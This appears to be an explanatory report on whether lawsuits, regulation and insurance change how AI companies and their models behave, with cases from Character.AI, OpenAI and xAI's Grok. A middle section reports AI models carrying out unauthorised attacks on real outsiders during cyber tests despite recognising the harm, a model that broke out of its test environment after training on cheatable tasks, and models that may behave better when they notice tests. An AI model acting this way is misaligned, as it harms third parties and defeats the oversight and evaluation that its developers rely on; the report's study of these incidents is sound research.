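A company can also respond by pointing to its terms of use. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It noted that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from getting around its safeguards. A company can instead withdraw the service, which ends both the harm and the benefit without changing the model. Schneier, who favours liability, expects it to make some current uses of agents commercially unworkable.

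Defenders of liability reply that a lawsuit costs a company more than the damages. Claimants can demand internal records and publish what they find. The Raines' complaint alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nobody had stepped in. If another such death followed, a jury might decide that the company had ignored a known danger and add punitive damages. If that prospect raised the chatbot company's expected cost from $5 million to $20 million, it would be cheaper to make the feature safe.

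More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. This argument is weaker when a case settles early, as Megan Garcia's did before any jury heard the evidence about Character.AI.

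### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Character.AI changed its app several times while families were suing it, so the dates are a useful place to start.

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues over the death of her son | Limits on sexual conversations with minors |
| December 2024 | Two families sue in Texas | A separate, more cautious model for under-18s |
| September and October 2025 | More families sue; the FTC demands information from seven chatbot companies; California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning such chatbots for minors | Announcement on 29 October that under-18s will lose open-ended chat |
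| 25 November 2025 | | The ban takes effect |
| October 2026 | Lawsuits, regulators and heavy losses | The company files for bankruptcy |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* points out that the first limits appeared on the day Garcia sued. The company can't have built them in a day. Either it had them ready and the lawsuit decided when it announced them, or it knew that the lawsuit was coming. The December change went deeper, because it gave teenagers a different model. The 2025 ban mainly changed who could use the product. It did nothing to make the adult model safer, and a teenager who passed for an adult could still use it.

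Character.AI's ban on children using its chatbots made age checks important. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reported that the company planned to ask for a face scan or identity document if its other methods failed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised questions.

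The ban meant that the company would lose users. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had already said that earlier protections had driven away much of the under-18 audience, and he expected to lose more. Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, reported about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10 per cent said they were minors. The ban therefore affected up to about 2 million declared minors, plus any who had lied about their age. A company that cared only about minimising what it paid in claims might have kept these users.

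Nobody appears to have measured whether teenagers came to less harm. Some may have moved to other chatbots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a Berkeley bioethics professor warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too suddenly might hurt themselves. A fair measurement would have to include that kind of harm and any harm on other chatbots.

*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) connects the ban with both lawsuits and regulators. The timing fits regulation at least as well as liability. The company announced the ban a year after Garcia sued and five months after a judge let most of her suit proceed, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after the senators published their bill. Anand denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision and called it the right thing to do,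 but he had an obvious reason to avoid saying anything that families could quote in court.

Character.ai soon filed for bankruptcy, which it attributed to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first and then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, gives more weight to the losses from running the service. Lawsuits may have hastened the end of a business that was failing anyway.

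In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Families with unpaid claims would have to share what is left with the other creditors, and buyers in such sales usually try to avoid taking on old claims. The threat of another lawsuit has little effect on a company in that position.

### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

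OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit on 26 August 2025, the day it was filed, with a post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, and it introduced them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive a warning if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply teenage settings to people who hadn't given their age.

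Those are changes to the product around the model, and a Washington Post columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, got past the parental controls in about five minutes. But in early October 2025 OpenAI also updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, to respond better to people in distress. It published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged that the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

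Of the company examples, this is the clearest case of a model's dispositions changing after a lawsuit. But OpenAI measured the change itself, against its own standard, and it measured the model's answers to test conversations, not what happened to people who have such conversations.

The lawsuit probably influenced which product changes OpenAI made. The Raines had asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced versions of both. The later improvement in the model is harder to attribute to the lawsuit, and some of it might have happened anyway. Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had said it was working on better ways to recognise distress. It also reported that the August version of GPT-5, released before the suit, gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies.

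In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of young users. Both were reviewing the company's plan to change its corporate structure, so it had a strong reason, unrelated to damages, to satisfy them. The same month, the FTC sent its demand for information and Adam's father testified at a Senate hearing.

### Grok's sexualised images

With xAI's Grok, most of the pressure came from governments. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in very little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

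On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could make such pictures but also amounted to charging for them. Over the next three days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, the day California announced its own investigation, X said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. On 15 January Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued over images of herself. Her suit can't have caused the earlier restrictions, although xAI's lawyers could surely have expected such suits.

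Reuters then tested how much had changed. Its reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused the same requests.

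Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. The contrast suggests that the company had put a filter on the account and left the model much as it was. xAI hasn't published anything that would confirm or refute this.

A federal law, the Take It Down Act, could also explain some of the caution. According to Axios, the act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. The removal duty didn't begin until May 2026, but a company building filters in January would have known it was coming.

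### What happened when testers warned a model

Telling Grok that somebody hadn't consented seems to have made little difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a similar problem much more carefully, after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

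In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident offline. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within its task and whether the attack would harm anyone.

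The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, most of its answers were that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large drop, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

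So giving a model an instruction worked much better than telling it a fact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise advises outside testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access. Warnings also work better on some models than others. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Anthropic examined the incident and found that the model went ahead much less often once researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

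Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios in which attacking an outsider would help the model finish its task.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
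| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. Neither trend is easy to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and the newer Anthropic models wrote this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or have become better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of zero may partly reflect a lack of skill.

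There is better evidence that training affects this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, behaving worse than it had before that training. Anthropic also found that adding more exercises in good conduct to training reduced the habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, which had helped lead Mythos 5 to conclude that its targets weren't real.

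A warning lasts for one task and depends on someone thinking to give it. Retraining affects every later use, but a developer can't easily confirm that it worked if the model can tell when it is being tested. A model can also correctly describe the harm it is about to do and do it anyway. That result is the important one for liability, so threatening the model with consequences would be a poor substitute for threatening the people who choose its training tasks.

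Companies have been making changes, although not obviously because of lawsuits. In April 2026, three months before the incidents became public, Anthropic froze its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty. After the incidents, it paused its hacking tests, added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. It gives the incidents and its own research as reasons and mentions no legal claim. Railway added a delay to deletions and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, each within days of a public failure and without a court order.

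### Evidence from hospitals, implants and data breaches

AI companies have faced serious lawsuits for only about two years. Researchers have had much longer to study liability in other fields, and have found some cases where it changed for one group of people but not for a similar one.

*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, examines how the threat of lawsuits affected care in American military hospitals. In the years studied, active-duty soldiers could not sue over careless treatment there, but their spouses could, and anyone could sue a civilian hospital. When some military hospitals closed, soldiers were sent to civilian ones, where they gained the right to sue. The paper estimates that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of liability therefore led doctors to provide extra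 tests and treatment, but this extra care didn't visibly help patients.

An integrator might respond to liability in the same way, by adding approval boxes that everyone clicks through. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and it is limited to doctors who weren't risking their own money, since patients who could sue a military hospital were suing the government. Engineers at an AI company are in much the same position.

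*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, points the other way. Five states limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Their hospitals went on to have more preventable complications, such as infections after surgery, than hospitals in states that made no such change. The increase grew over several years. If AI companies react as slowly, changes made within a week of a lawsuit may be a poor guide to the long-run effects of liability. The study can't rule out that something else caused the increase in those five states.

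Medical implants are the closest parallel to an AI supply chain. In the late 1980s jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, reports that implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to patents for other medical devices.

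A model developer might likewise refuse to supply clinics if patients could sue it whenever an integrator went bankrupt. It would give up more than DuPont did, though, because the model is a much larger part of the product's value. The study also relies on patents, which measure invention rather than safety, so it can't show whether the implants nobody developed would have helped or hurt patients.

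Laws that require companies to disclose failures can embarrass a company even if it never pays damages. American states began requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data at different times during the 2000s. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in timing to compare reports of identity theft made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The figure is rough because many victims never report the crime or learn how the thief got their details. The reduction may have come both from companies protecting data better and from customers protecting themselves after a warning.

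These results make it likely that liability will change what AI companies do, but they give much less reason to expect the changes to be large or to be the ones injured people would have chosen.

### How insurers could reward safer systems

Insurance can make companies feel the cost of harm if the insurer charges careless customers more, though sceptics see it as one of the ways companies avoid feeling that cost.

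Suppose an integrator's appointment assistant has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a £150,000 injury at a clinic, and a confirmation message would cut that to 0.5 per cent. The integrator has promised to cover such claims. An insurer that charges the expected loss plus £250 for its own costs would charge the integrator £3,250 a year without the message and £1,000 with it.

| | Expected claims | Premium |
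|---|---|---|
| Without the message | £3,000 | £3,250 |
| With the message | £750 | £1,000 |

If the message costs £600 a year to provide, the integrator saves £1,650 by adding it. The saving appears on next year's bill, so the integrator has a reason to add the message even if it doesn't expect a lawsuit. But the insurer has to know which assistants have the message. If it can't tell, and half of them do, it will charge everyone about £2,125, and no integrator will save money by adding the message.

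Insurers can also set conditions, such as keeping logs or testing each new version of the model before patients use it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to audits against a safety standard that it helped to write. Armilla, a Canadian firm working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model and sells cover in case it later performs worse than it did at the start. This cover rewards an integrator for watching for decline, but it doesn't help much with an assistant that gave wrong answers at the same rate all along.

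The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the data or the motive to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for safety research can't stop its competitors from using the results, and it can often protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or refusing to cover the risk.

Many insurers now have wording they can use to exclude AI claims. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes a business's general liability coverage for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. These exclusions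 are optional, so a business such as a clinic has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered.

An exclusion affects rich and poor companies differently. Without insurance, an integrator with plenty of money bears the whole risk, so the confirmation message still saves it an average of £2,250 a year in claims. An integrator with only £30,000 to lose would save an average of £450, which is less than the message costs, so it would leave the message out. The patient would then be more likely to be injured and less likely to be compensated.

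The exclusions could still lead to better insurance eventually. An ordinary policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it by accident, but an insurer that hasn't thought about a risk doesn't reward anyone for reducing it. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. American insurers began excluding data breaches from general policies in 2014, and companies increasingly bought separate cyber insurance. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. Six years is a long time to wait for insurers to require precautions for AI, though, and small clinics might not buy a separate policy at all.

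The largest developers may be too big a risk for insurers to cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the amount much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that pays its own claims still has a financial incentive to avoid them, but no insurer inspects its tests or charges it more when they go badly.

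### A study that could separate the causes

At Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation came at almost the same time, while engineers were improving the products anyway. Studying those three companies more closely won't separate the effects of each on how their AI systems behave. A researcher would need to compare similar companies whose legal liability changed at different times.

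The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could provide some evidence of whether liability changes how AI systems behave, because member states are adopting it at different times, with Germany ahead of Austria. News about AI accidents reaches both countries and the AI Act applies in both, so these are less likely to explain a difference between them. Systems with different uses can also be compared. Businesses can't use the directive to claim for their own losses, so it adds much more liability for an assistant that advises patients than for one that sorts a company's invoices.

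A researcher could send the same test requests to both kinds of product in both groups of countries, before the directive applies and again a year or two later. The number of seriously wrong responses per 1,000 requests might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Product and country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants, early states | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Consumer assistants, late states | 80 | 60 | −20 |
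| Business tools, early states | 70 | 45 | −25 |
| Business tools, late states | 70 | 50 | −20 |

Liability led to an estimated 15 fewer errors per 1,000, compared with the 40 in the first row that a simple before-and-after comparison would credit to the directive. Consumer assistants also improved by 20 in the late states, where the new liability hadn't yet taken effect, so better models and publicity probably explain 20 of the 40. The remaining 20 could still reflect something else that happened in the early states, such as stricter local regulators. That should have affected business tools too, and they improved by 5 more in the early states than in the late ones. Subtracting those 5 from the remaining 20 gives the estimate of 15.

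The researcher would need about 18,500 requests in each group, both before and after, to get that estimate to within 10 either way. The study would also need many different companies, because thousands of answers from one assistant mostly show how that assistant works. The requests would have to look like ordinary customers' messages, or the products might behave better only because their models detected a test. The researcher should also record each product's model version, instructions and permissions, to find out whether a company had changed the model or only the software around it.

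The design has a weakness that better data won't fix. An integrator that sells across Europe may improve its assistant everywhere as soon as Germany makes it liable. The assistant would then improve in Austria too, and the study would underestimate the effect of liability. The problem is worse for the models themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models around the world, so no country can serve as a comparison.

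An insurer could run a cleaner experiment on integrators by offering a randomly chosen half of its customers a discount for adding a confirmation step, then comparing the two groups' claims and test results after a year. Both groups would read the same news, face the same regulators and buy the same models, so any difference beyond chance would come from the discount.
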